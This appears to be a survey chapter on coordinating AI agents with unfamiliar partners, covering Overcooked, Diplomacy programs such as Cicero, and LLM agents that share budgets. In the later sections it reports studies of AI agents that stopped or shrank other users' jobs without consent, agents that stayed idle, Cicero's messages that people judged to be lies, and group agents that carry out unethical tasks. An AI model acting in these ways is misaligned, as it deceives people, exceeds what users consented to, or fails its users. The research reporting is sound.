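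An agent may not need to know its partner in advance if it can learn quickly enough. Suppose the two play many rounds, and the partner follows one of $N$ fixed rules. Each round, the agent can predict the action given by the majority of the rules that fit the partner's play so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so the agent makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, or fewer than ten for a thousand possible rules.

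Inferring a partner's rule from their actions doesn't help in a game that lasts one round or in which a single mistake is disastrous. People also change their rules as they play, and they might follow far more than a thousand different rules. Type inference can use human records to set the starting probabilities $P(k)$, so that the agent begins by expecting a person and then corrects those probabilities as it observes the partner's actions.

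### Adapting to a partner during play

An agent trained with many partners could in principle learn to do this by itself, but often it doesn't. Ni and colleagues argue that training tends to settle on a generalist policy that does tolerably well with everyone. In their signalling game, where Bob has to work out Alice's code, Bob can score 0 with any partner by always declining to guess. This is better than committing to one code, which usually loses points, and much easier to learn than remembering each partner's signals. As they added more partners to the training pool, a single agent trained on all of them fell further behind one that chose among specialists.

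A method presented in 2026 sorts partners into clusters whose members do well in cross-play, and trains one specialist for each cluster. It identifies a new partner's cluster using *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what others believe and intend. For each cluster, a neural network learns to predict what that cluster's members will do next, such as fetch an onion or deliver a dish. A general network learns to predict this for partners from all the clusters. During the game, the agent switches to the specialist for the cluster whose network's predictions best match those of the general network.

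This approach matched or beat a single best response in six of seven Overcooked kitchens with full information, and in all seven when each cook could see only part of the kitchen. It also benefited more from larger pools than the single best response did. But Ni and colleagues tested it only with simulated partners, and the agent has to pick its first specialist at random.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents a related method, TALENTS, which builds on GAMMA. It also learns a generative model from recorded games, but then groups the values of $z$ into $K$ clusters and trains an agent that takes the partner's cluster as an input. At each step of a game, the decoder for each cluster $c$ predicts the partner's next action. Its loss is $\ell_c = -\log p(a \mid z_c, o)$, where $a$ is the action the partner actually took and $o$ is the current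 observation. The agent updates its weight $w_c$ for each cluster in two steps:

$$\tilde{w}_c = \frac{w_c\, e^{-\eta \ell_c}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\eta \ell_j}}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

The left-hand formula is Bayes' rule when the learning rate $\eta$ is 1. The right-hand formula, *fixed share*, gives every cluster a small minimum weight, which matters when people change their strategy. Suppose there are two clusters, and each of the partner's actions is three times as likely under the correct cluster as under the other. After 50 steps in the first cluster, the partner switches to the second. With Bayes' rule alone, the agent would need about 50 more steps to detect the switch, whereas with fixed share and $\alpha = 0.01$ it would need about five.

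With fixed share, the total loss in predicting the partner's actions provably stays close to that of the best sequence of clusters, as long as that sequence changes rarely. This doesn't guarantee a minimum score for the team. In an experiment where the partner changed halfway through the game, a version without fixed share failed to adjust and lost reward.

The kitchens in this study had two recipes and time limits on orders. The table gives average scores with 12 unfamiliar simulated partners, when all three methods trained on a population of agents with private preferences.

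| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS beat GAMMA in every kitchen, but it was no better than the simple method in Ring and worse in Forced Coordination. There, an agent can't earn any reward with an incompetent partner, so practice with such partners teaches it little. Choosing difficult partners more often, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, made this problem worse.

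In a study with 119 people, TALENTS scored significantly higher than both alternatives ($F(2,166) = 5.76$, $p = 0.003$). Participants also rated it above the single best response for trust and how smoothly the team worked. TALENTS trained without human data, but it can adapt only to partners who resemble those in its training games.

CooT, short for Coordination Transformer, has no explicit clusters. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, train a network of the type used in language models to read a record of recent games and predict the best action for the current partner. They start with 36 partners that have private preferences, as in Yu and colleagues' method, and train a best response to each. The network receives a state $s$ and a record $C$ of five games with the same partner, and learns to reproduce the best response's action $\hat{a}$ by minimising

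$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\hat{a} \mid s, C).$$

Because the state comes from a different point in the data, the network has to infer from the record what kind of partner it has, and can't just continue the recorded game. The record is empty when CooT starts playing with a new partner. After each game, that game enters the record and the oldest one drops out, while the network's weights stay the same.

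Across five Overcooked kitchens with unfamiliar simulated partners, CooT averaged 68.8 points, compared with 56.2 for Yu and colleagues' method and 41.8 for the entropy method. Retraining Yu and colleagues' agent during the test raised its average by only 0.2 points. CooT improved over about its first 15 games with a partner, and when Wang and colleagues swapped the partner, it recovered within six games. Giving CooT a record of more than five past games made it play worse, probably because the older games no longer reflected how the partner was playing.

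CooT still falls well short of agents trained specifically for each partner. It averaged 57% of their score, and only 30% in Counter Circuit.

Wang and colleagues also had 36 people play in Coordination Ring, playing eight games in a row with each AI partner. The table compares average scores in that kitchen. The last row shows an agent that copies the recorded best responses but has no record of previous games.

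| Method | With simulated partners | With people |
|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Maximum entropy population | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| Copied best responses | 26.2 | 51.0 |

Half of the participants chose CooT as the best partner. Its lead in points is less certain, since the reported margins are 9.5 points for CooT and 5.1 for the entropy method. Hidden-Utility Self-Play, whose training partners were built by the same procedure as the simulated partners, had the highest average with simulated partners and the lowest with people. Success with such simulated partners is therefore weak evidence of success with people, and this limitation also applies to Ni and colleagues' results.

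CooT and TALENTS were tested in different kitchens and compared with different methods, so these studies don't show which is better. TALENTS can adapt within a game, while CooT starts its first game with an empty record and needs several games to reach its best performance. Wang and colleagues suggest filling the record beforehand with games from similar partners. Recorded human games would be an obvious choice, and they would help most in the first game, when CooT has no other information about its human partner.

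## Mixed motives and more than two players

Partners who share a reward can follow any of several equally good conventions, as long as they all follow the same one. Players with mixed motives each have a reason to hold out for the convention they like best, so an agent that acts for one of them has to bargain as well as coordinate.

### Bargaining over which equilibrium to play

The standard example is Bach or Stravinsky, where two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, use this version:

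| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both choosing Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Stravinsky. If each insists on their favourite, both get 0. In a third equilibrium, the row player chooses Bach with probability 2/3 and the column player with probability 1/3. They then choose differently in five cases out of nine, and the row player averages 1.33 and the column player 0.67, so each would do better by giving in to the other.

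Players who meet many times can also take turns. Common measures of joint welfare disagree about which outcome is best:

| Outcome | Average payoffs | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Taking turns | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |

A utilitarian maximises the sum of the players' payoffs, and an egalitarian maximises the lower payoff. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the players' gains over no agreement, in which case each player here would get 0.

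Stastny and colleagues call a game a *mixed-motive coordination problem* if this kind of disagreement leads to an inefficient outcome. More exactly, there must be two welfare measures $w$ and $w'$, each of which some equilibrium maximises. If player 1 follows its part of the first equilibrium and player 2 its part of the second, the resulting pair $(\pi_1^{w}, \pi_2^{w'})$ must not be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that some other pair of policies would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

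When the same players repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, all three measures favour mutual cooperation, and the difficulty is the temptation to defect. In Bach or Stravinsky, the difficulty is agreeing on a concert, since nobody gains by backing out once the players have agreed.

Methods that work for social dilemmas can therefore fail here. Stastny and colleagues tested a method in which an agent learns to maximise a chosen welfare measure and punishes a partner who departs from the resulting policy. In the repeated game, two separately trained utilitarian agents averaged 3.87 and 0.97, and two agents trained to avoid inequality averaged 2 each. When a utilitarian agent was paired with an inequality-averse one, both earned 0. With a second method, in which each agent takes account of how its own changes affect the other's learning, agents averaged 2.69 and 1.34 with their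 training partners. With partners from other training runs, they averaged only 1.30 and 0.70, about what the third equilibrium would have given them.

Being flexible doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agents first announce which solutions they would accept, and then pick one at random from those they both accept. In the driving problem, an agent loses nothing by accepting both sides of the road. In Bach or Stravinsky, if both agents accept "always Bach" and "always Stravinsky", the row player averages 3 and the column player averages 1.5. But if the row player announces only "always Bach", it gets 4 and its flexible partner gets 1. If both players accept only their favorite, they have no solution in common and get nothing.

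Stastny and colleagues compare a trained policy to a house buyer in one of Schelling's examples. The buyer's board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for months, so a seller who knows this must accept that price or lose the sale, unless the seller has made an opposite commitment. Developers who train agents separately may unknowingly make such commitments. The developers could avoid a clash by agreeing on a welfare measure beforehand, though Stastny and colleagues expect full agreement to be impractical in complex systems.

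In the *ultimatum game*, self-play can settle on a bargain that people won't accept. A proposer offers a responder part of 10 points. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest; otherwise, both get nothing. Any split can be an equilibrium. If the responder refuses anything below 5, the proposer does best to offer 5, and given that offer, the responder can't gain by changing the rule. The same is true for a minimum of 1 or 3.

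In self-play, the responder always loses points by refusing a positive offer, so it can learn to accept anything, and the proposer then learns to offer 1. In experiments, many people turn down offers this low, even though that means giving up a point. An agent that has learned to offer 1 gets nothing from these people, when an equal split would have earned it 5.

### DORA and the limits of computing power

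Diplomacy adds the problem of finding allies. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA without human data. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of orders in a turn, so a neural network first proposes a short list for each player, and DORA adds variations that would do well against the other players' current plans. It then uses regret to approximate an equilibrium among these options, while a second network estimates the score each position will lead to. Both networks learn from the result.

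In the two-player, zero-sum version, DORA played 26 games against top players. It won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 78% after a correction for luck. This score was superhuman, but a program trained only to exploit DORA beat it about 90% of the time.

With seven players, a program as good as its opponents would average a score of about 14.3%. The table shows the scores of one copy of a program playing against six copies of another. DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot uses human data to plan one turn ahead.

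| Single copy | Six opponents | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA could still beat weak imitators of people, but it scored below an equal share against SearchBot. The last two rows show that lack of skill doesn't fully explain this, because DORA also did badly against a second version of itself that differed only in its random seed. In Diplomacy, a small mismatch between allies can ruin a plan. If one player supports an attack from Munich and the ally attacks from Kiel, the support is useless, though either plan would have worked if both had followed it.

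More computing power would bring DORA closer to an equilibrium, but not necessarily the one people play, because the rules don't determine which one that is. In later experiments, Bakhtin and colleagues measured how often programs' most probable orders matched those of people in about 630 recorded games. DORA moved further from human play as it trained, and so did a version that started from networks trained on human games. Starting from human play therefore isn't enough if nothing keeps the agent near it.

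An earlier version did better when its designers kept using the human-trained network to generate proposals throughout training. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six copies of DORA. Human data had led it to a different equilibrium that worked much better with humanlike players.

### piKL: maximising reward while staying close to human play

Imitating people keeps an agent near human conventions, but it also copies their mistakes and often produces weaker play than theirs. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning in a method called *piKL*. It starts from an *anchor policy* $\tau_i$, which a network learns by behaviour cloning, as with the cloned partners in Overcooked. Player $i$ then maximises

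$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward and

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

measures how far the policy departs from the anchor. A large $\lambda$ keeps the player close to human habits, while a small one lets it pursue reward.

To plan a turn, piKL simulates many rounds of play among all the players. Let $Q^{t-1}_i(a)$ be the average reward that action $a$ would have earned against the others' play in the rounds before round $t$. The new policy is

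$$\pi^t_i(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}_i(a) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right).$$

The term $\kappa$ smooths the early rounds and shrinks towards zero. Without it, the rule becomes

$$\pi^t_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}_i(a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

which is exactly the policy that maximises $U_i$ for the given values of $Q$. The final prediction is the average of the policies over all rounds.

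In the ultimatum game, for example, suppose that human proposers offer 5 points 80% of the time and 1 point otherwise, and that responders always accept 5 but accept 1 only 40% of the time. These percentages are the anchor.

With $\lambda = 1$ and both players starting at the anchor, an offer of 5 is worth 5 points to the proposer, and an offer of 1 is worth $0.4 \times 9 = 3.6$. The proposer's odds of offering 5 are therefore

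$$\frac{0.8\, e^{5}}{0.2\, e^{3.6}} = 4\, e^{1.4} \approx 16,$$

or about 94%. Accepting low offers earns the responder $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$ points more on average than refusing them. Its odds of accepting are $\frac{0.4}{0.6}\, e^{0.2} \approx 0.81$, or about 45%. After many rounds, the proposer offers 5 about 93% of the time and the responder accepts low offers about 42% of the time, so both stay close to human play.

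With $\lambda = 0.1$, the same procedure raises the responder's probability of accepting a low offer to 83% in the first round, which makes such an offer worth about 7.5 points to the proposer. The two players soon settle on the split of 9 and 1 instead, much as self-play might. The penalty preserves the human bargain only if it is large enough relative to the rewards.

Jacob and colleagues prove that, for any number of players, the final policy's divergence from the anchor is at most about $D_i/\lambda$, where $D_i$ is an upper bound on the player's reward. In a two-player zero-sum game, the policies also come close to an ordinary equilibrium if $\lambda$ is small.

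In Diplomacy, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so useful values of $\lambda$ are smaller. If the anchor favours two actions equally, but one has an expected score one percentage point higher, that action is 1.1 times as likely with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 22,000 times as likely with $\lambda = 0.001$. At 0.1, the program matched pure imitation in predicting human orders and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation policy. At 0.001, Jacob and colleagues found it stronger and better at predicting people than similar planning without a penalty. Staying closer to human play did not weaken the program here, probably because it helped the program work with humanlike players.

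### DiL-piKL and the Diplodocus tournament

Using a single $\lambda$ assumes that all players are equally attached to human habits. *DiL-piKL* replaces it with a probability distribution, from which every player draws a value in each simulated round. Some players can therefore imitate humans closely while others plan mainly for their own gain. Diplodocus, which Bakhtin and colleagues built with this method, usually assigns equal probability to 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

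Diplodocus then chooses its own orders with the lowest of these values. It can therefore predict that other players may behave like typical people while being less restricted itself. In the ultimatum example, an agent could predict the responder with $\lambda = 1$ and choose its own offer with $\lambda = 0.1$. It would expect people to refuse a low offer often enough to make that offer worth only about 3.7 points, so it would almost always make the fair offer of 5.

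The designers also used DiL-piKL during self-play so that the network that evaluates positions would learn from games between strong but humanlike players. Diplodocus uses larger values of $\lambda$ on the first turn, which makes its openings more varied and more humanlike.

The test was a tournament of 200 games without messages, with 62 human participants from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew a program was playing but not which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus, which were trained with different ranges of $\lambda$, played 50 games each. DORA and BRBot also played 50 games each. BRBot was trained as a best response to cloned human players. The ranking covers the 43 participants with at least five games and adjusts for the strength of their opponents.

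| Program | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Diplodocus clearly did better than an equal share, but Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are too large to show that it surpasses the best people, or even BRBot. In games among programs, its lead over BRBot was much larger, with 28–29% against BRBot's 18%. They think a best response to clones relies too much on mistakes that clones make and people don't. Three experts judged the tournament games without knowing which program was which, and all of them picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

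Diplodocus played well with people without playing exactly like them. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), experienced players recall that it often abandoned areas that people would consider vital to push into others that were easier to defend. One player suspected that experts could raise their average scores by copying this, but disliked the risk of throwing away a good game.

### Cicero and what its messages contributed

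Players in the full game also negotiate. In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, presented Cicero, which combines this kind of planning with language models trained on human games. Over 40,000 of these games included messages, almost 13 million in all. During a turn, Cicero works as follows:

1. A model reads the board and the conversation and predicts each player's orders. These predictions serve as the anchor policy, so a promise to retreat makes a retreat more likely.
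2. DiL-piKL adjusts the predictions for what each player stands to gain. If breaking the promise would pay, a retreat becomes less likely again.
3. Cicero chooses the orders that do best against these predictions, with a small penalty for departing from what its own messages suggest.
4. A second language model writes messages that fit the orders Cicero plans for itself and hopes for from its partner. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would probably hurt Cicero's position.

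In one example, Cicero played France and proposed a truce to England, and its moves depended on England's reply. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat and withdrew its fleet. When England was hostile, Cicero expected an attack, so it used its fleet to attack England and left its armies on the coast to defend. When England agreed on condition that Cicero leave two positions open, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place.

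Cicero then played 40 games in an online league, where its 82 opponents weren't told that they were facing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues took this to show that Cicero had succeeded in cooperating and negotiating with people through largely honest messages. They acknowledged that Cicero considered a message's effect only on the current turn, not on its relationship with another player over the whole game.

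*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) argues that Cicero wins mainly through tactics. In 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and the rest could not. The messages were unrestricted, limited to talk about moves, or random lines from old games. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while even the best kind of message added only about 0.2 compared with random messages, with a margin of error that included zero.

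They also ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. A copy of Cicero won 20. This overstates its advantage, because Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. A comparison by country is fairer, and Cicero ended with more centres on average than people playing the same country did, for all seven countries.

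Cicero's messages were less impressive. When one person suggested a move to another who had been planning something else, the suggestion succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's suggestions to people. People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. An automatic check found that Cicero broke promises less often than people did, but only about half of the broken promises it flagged were real. People also knew that some of their opponents were programs, which may have made them more suspicious than Cicero's opponents in the league.

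The evidence that tactics explain Cicero's success is strong but incomplete. Copies of Cicero play the same way, so messages between them may add little information, and the 180 games don't show how much messages help in games with people. To test that, Wongkamjan and colleagues would have needed to stop Cicero from sending messages in some of the human games. Diplodocus achieved a similar average score without any messages, which supports their view, though it faced different people under different rules. There is also some support for the opposite view, because Cicero's tactics depend on conversation. It uses people's messages to predict their moves, so it could benefit from those messages even if it persuades nobody.

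Newer language models can play the full game without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) developed a text description of the board that lets a 24-billion-parameter model finish games reliably. Larger models played best, and smaller ones played adequately. *DipLLM* (2025) instead trains a language model specifically for the version of Diplomacy without messages and tests it against other programs, including Cicero. Such matches compare tactical strength but can't show how well a model cooperates with people.

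### When each person has a separate agent

Language-model agents now face mixed motives outside games, when several people's agents share a budget or a calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 simulated scenarios to compare a single agent serving all the users, called the coordinator, with separate agents for each user that could message each other. The table shows results for two Anthropic models as a percentage of the best possible outcome or, for the clinic, as the percentage of cases handled successfully.

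| Shared resource | Model | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured one user's special request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the separate agents did.

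Greed explains only part of this, because many agents with the shared budget did nothing. As groups grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on OpenAI and Alibaba models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Groups usually scored higher in runs with such interference, so a group can score well while its agents do things users would object to.

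The personal assistants often failed because of timing. The special request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before receiving it. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for retrying alone.

Other remedies resemble the agreement on a welfare measure that Stastny and colleagues recommend. In the queue for software changes, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's order of priority and had a lead agent announce which change to drop. Both models then reached 97%, more than the coordinator. At the clinic, firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller raised Opus 5's success rate to 95%. These remedies worked because somebody had the authority to set a common rule, and agents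 acting for unrelated people may have nobody with that authority.

The comparison favours the coordinator in one respect, because the budget score is the total value of finished jobs, while each agent worked for one user and wasn't told to maximise the total. Opus 5 also spread the results more evenly among users than most other models did, which an egalitarian might prefer. Neither point excuses the agents that stayed idle, since their users gained nothing from it.

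Paliskara and colleagues distinguish their work from tests such as GovSim, where language models share a resource that they can use up, and CoopEval, which compares ways to sustain cooperation in social dilemmas. Those tests score payoffs in a game, not results for users. Agents can also fail by underusing a shared resource, as *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports.

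### More players with a shared reward

Extra players make coordination harder even if everyone wants the same thing. Suppose each driver is equally likely to have learned to keep left or right, and traffic flows only if they all match. Two drivers match half the time, but five match only one time in sixteen. The same effect appears in Hanabi, where the agents that Forkel and colleagues trained with an ordinary entropy bonus did far worse across training runs with three players than with two.

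With more players, an agent also has to predict the behavior of more partners. If each of four partners could be one of ten types, there are 10,000 possible teams. The task is easier if the partners already know each other, because a newcomer can watch them and copy the convention they share.

Larger teams also have to divide the work. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, which summarises an August 2026 Anthropic study, coordination became much harder once agents relied on each other's work. A shared goal doesn't ensure acceptable behaviour. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, who study teams of AI agents with a common goal, warn that agents trained to behave well individually can still carry out unethical or illegal tasks as a group.

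## From new partners to new environments

Most of the Overcooked agents described so far were each trained and tested in a single kitchen. Moving a pot by two squares can make such an agent useless. An agent may have to deal with a new partner, a new environment, or both.

| | Familiar environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar partner** | Self-play in the training kitchen | Self-play in a new kitchen |
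| **New partner** | Cross-play, or play with people, in the training kitchen | Cross-play, or play with people, in a new kitchen |

Other-play and Fictitious Co-Play address the bottom left cell, but a household robot would have to work in the bottom right one. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers can't study the two changes separately, because the layout determines what the partners have to coordinate. A narrow passage forces them to give way to each other, and a divided kitchen forces them to split the work.

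### One agent for many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues first suggested in 2019 that training one agent on many kitchens might also help it coordinate with people. Such an agent might need general habits of coordination instead of a routine for one kitchen. Self-play could then become viable, because agents would be "forced to learn the same protocols that humans would use". If this is right, the agents will coordinate better with unfamiliar partners, and they will do so by converging on humanlike habits.

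McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) ran an early test in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained agents in self-play on 1 to 10,000 generated levels of four games, then paired agents from separate populations on 100 new levels. In Overcooked, an agent earned more on the new levels when it or its partner had trained on more levels. Agents trained on about 1,000 levels did almost as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

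This flexibility had a drawback. On a level that all the agents had practised, pairs scored highest after training on 100 or 1,000 levels, and lower after 10,000. The benefit of varied training also depended on the game. HarvestPatch is a mixed-motive game in which six players pick apples that grow back only if the players leave some nearby. Agents earned most if they had trained on a single level and joined a group that had trained on 10,000, and least if they had trained on 10,000 and joined a group that had trained on one. Varied training seems to have helped the other players more than the agent that received it.

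### Cross-Environment Cooperation

McKee and colleagues didn't test their agents with people. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, did. Write $J(\pi, \pi'; m)$ for the reward that policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ can expect to earn together in environment $m$. Methods with a partner population $\mathcal{P}$ keep $m$ fixed and look for the policy that maximises

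$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi, \pi'; m)\right].$$

*Cross-Environment Cooperation* does the reverse. It draws a new environment from a distribution $\mathcal{M}$ for each game, and the agent's only partner is its own copy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[J(\pi, \pi; m)\right].$$

Jha and colleagues first tried this in a small game called Dual Destination. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid with two green squares. They lose a point every step and earn 3 for each step in which they stand on different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents, so one self-play pair may send the red agent up and another may send it down. Fictitious Co-Play learned to adapt to either choice but failed when the squares moved.

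The cross-environment agent trained with random positions and never on the fixed version. It still scored 0.931 there with partners from other training runs, on a scale where 1 means earning the full reward from the first step. An agent that responded perfectly would have scored 0.955, a difference equivalent to arriving less than two steps late.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates kitchens as follows:

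1. Pick one of the five original kitchens at random and remove everything except the walls.
2. Put an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving counter in random places that a cook can reach.
3. Add more of these objects on walls that are still free.
4. Place the cooks at random, one in each half if a wall divides the kitchen.
5. Turn half of the kitchens by 90 degrees.
6. Discard any kitchen whose objects are in the same places as in a test kitchen.

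The program can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens. Jha and colleagues compared their agent with ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and *Efficient End-to-End Training* (E3T). An E3T agent practises with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random, and learns to predict its partner's actions. For each of the three comparison methods, the team trained a separate agent on each of the original kitchens. All agents trained for 3 billion steps.

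In cross-play, the cross-environment agent had the highest average score across the original kitchens, even though, unlike its rivals, it had not trained in them. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero in 100 new kitchens. Training the cross-environment agent for another 100 million steps in one original kitchen raised its score there but lowered its score in the 100 new ones.

The results with people were more mixed. Forty people played in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. The cross-environment agent scored significantly higher with them than Fictitious Co-Play did ($p < 0.001$), but E3T scored higher still. People nevertheless rated the cross-environment agent the most adaptive and the least frustrating, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that giving way to a person can lower the score if the person's plan is poor. E3T also had the advantage of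 training in the kitchen where the test took place.

In a revised version of their paper, Ruhdorfer and colleagues question how new the test kitchens were, because Jha and colleagues trained on variations of them. The objects had moved, but the walls were the same or turned on their side. The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge generates training kitchens without using the test layouts, and the methods that Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried there mostly failed. Only PAIRED, a method in which a second neural network learns to design the training kitchens, partly succeeded. Jha and colleagues point out that the challenge doesn't prevent impossible kitchens, such as ones where no cook can reach a pot. Both objections are reasonable, and together they mean that success in new kitchens depends heavily on which kitchens the agent trains in.

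### Why varied kitchens can stand in for varied partners

An agent can learn to work with strangers without meeting any in training, partly because a changing environment keeps it from memorising movements. In a fixed kitchen, it can learn to walk to the third square from the left and interact. When the kitchen changes, it has to learn that onions go into a pot, wherever the pot is. Jha and colleagues show the difference in Counter Circuit. One self-play agent had learned to circle clockwise and another anticlockwise, and the two struggled when paired. The cross-environment agent used both pots and could work with either self-play agent.

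An unfamiliar partner also leads an agent into situations it has never practised. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues expanded agents' training to include situations that might arise with an unknown partner, and agents from separate runs then coordinated successfully in Overcooked. This suggests that many failures in the original kitchens come from agents not knowing what to do in an unfamiliar position, rather than from clashing conventions. Varied kitchens put agents in many such positions.

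Some habits are also useful in every kitchen and with every partner, and Jha and colleagues think avoiding collisions is one of them. Their agent may also adjust during a game, since its network has a memory. Without it, the agent never earned a positive score in Dual Destination.

None of these explanations requires agents from different runs to settle on the same convention, and a later experiment found that they may not.

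### Foraging and the conventions that survive

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), by Zhang, Liang and colleagues, uses a foraging game in which two agents must reach the same goal, A or B, and stay there. Neither earns anything until both have arrived. The goals' locations vary from game to game.

All the methods did well with a familiar partner and goal positions. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. Cross-Environment Cooperation handled moved goals, but lost reward when its partner came from another training run. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, it earned about half as much reward as the method Zhang and colleagues propose.

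Suppose the ten levers in the lever game stand in a row that both players can see, and their order changes before every game. Two copies of an agent can still learn to pull the leftmost lever that gives a reward of 1. A second training run may learn to pull the rightmost one, and agents from the two runs will usually fail when paired. Changing the environment eliminates conventions that depend on a particular place, but not a rule that both players can apply in any layout. Other-play would also eliminate this rule, but cross-environment training does not, because both players see the same layout. A foraging agent could likewise learn "always go to A" or "go to the upper goal".

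Jha and colleagues found that varied environments were enough in Dual Destination, which looks like the foraging problem with the opposite aim. One likely difference is that when positions are random, the two agents in Dual Destination are often closest to different squares, so each can take the nearer one without a convention. In foraging, one agent has to give up its closer goal in that situation, and the agents need a rule for deciding which agent does.

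A clash also does less harm in most Overcooked kitchens than in foraging, because one cook can finish a soup alone while the other gets in the way. Jha and colleagues' results suggest that the number of solutions matters too. When they added two pink squares to Dual Destination, so that the agents could also earn the reward there, their agent's score with new partners in the fixed version fell from 0.931 to 0.404. Fictitious Co-Play scored 0.251.

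Separate cross-environment runs also produce agents with different conventions in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues found that when these agents stood in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring with an onion, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. The team also calculated how much agents' action probabilities varied in the same situation, with 0 meaning that all agents behaved identically. Across the five original kitchens, the average was 0.299 for cross-environment agents and 0.309 for the ordinary self-play agents that serve as partners in Fictitious Co-Play. The cross-environment agents were more alike in Coordination Ring, at 0.245 against 0.384, but less alike in Asymmetric Advantages.

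These figures count against the second prediction in Carroll and colleagues' conjecture, though they don't measure compatibility, since agents can behave differently without clashing. Training in many kitchens makes agents better at working with unfamiliar partners, but it doesn't reliably teach them the same habits as one another, let alone human habits.

### Cross-Environment Co-Play

If separate runs still produce different conventions, a new agent can practise with them. Zhang and colleagues' method, *Cross-Environment Co-Play*, has two stages:

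1. Train several partners separately, each in self-play across many generated environments. As in Fictitious Co-Play, keep an early, a middle and a final version of each.
2. Train a new agent with a randomly chosen partner in a randomly chosen environment.

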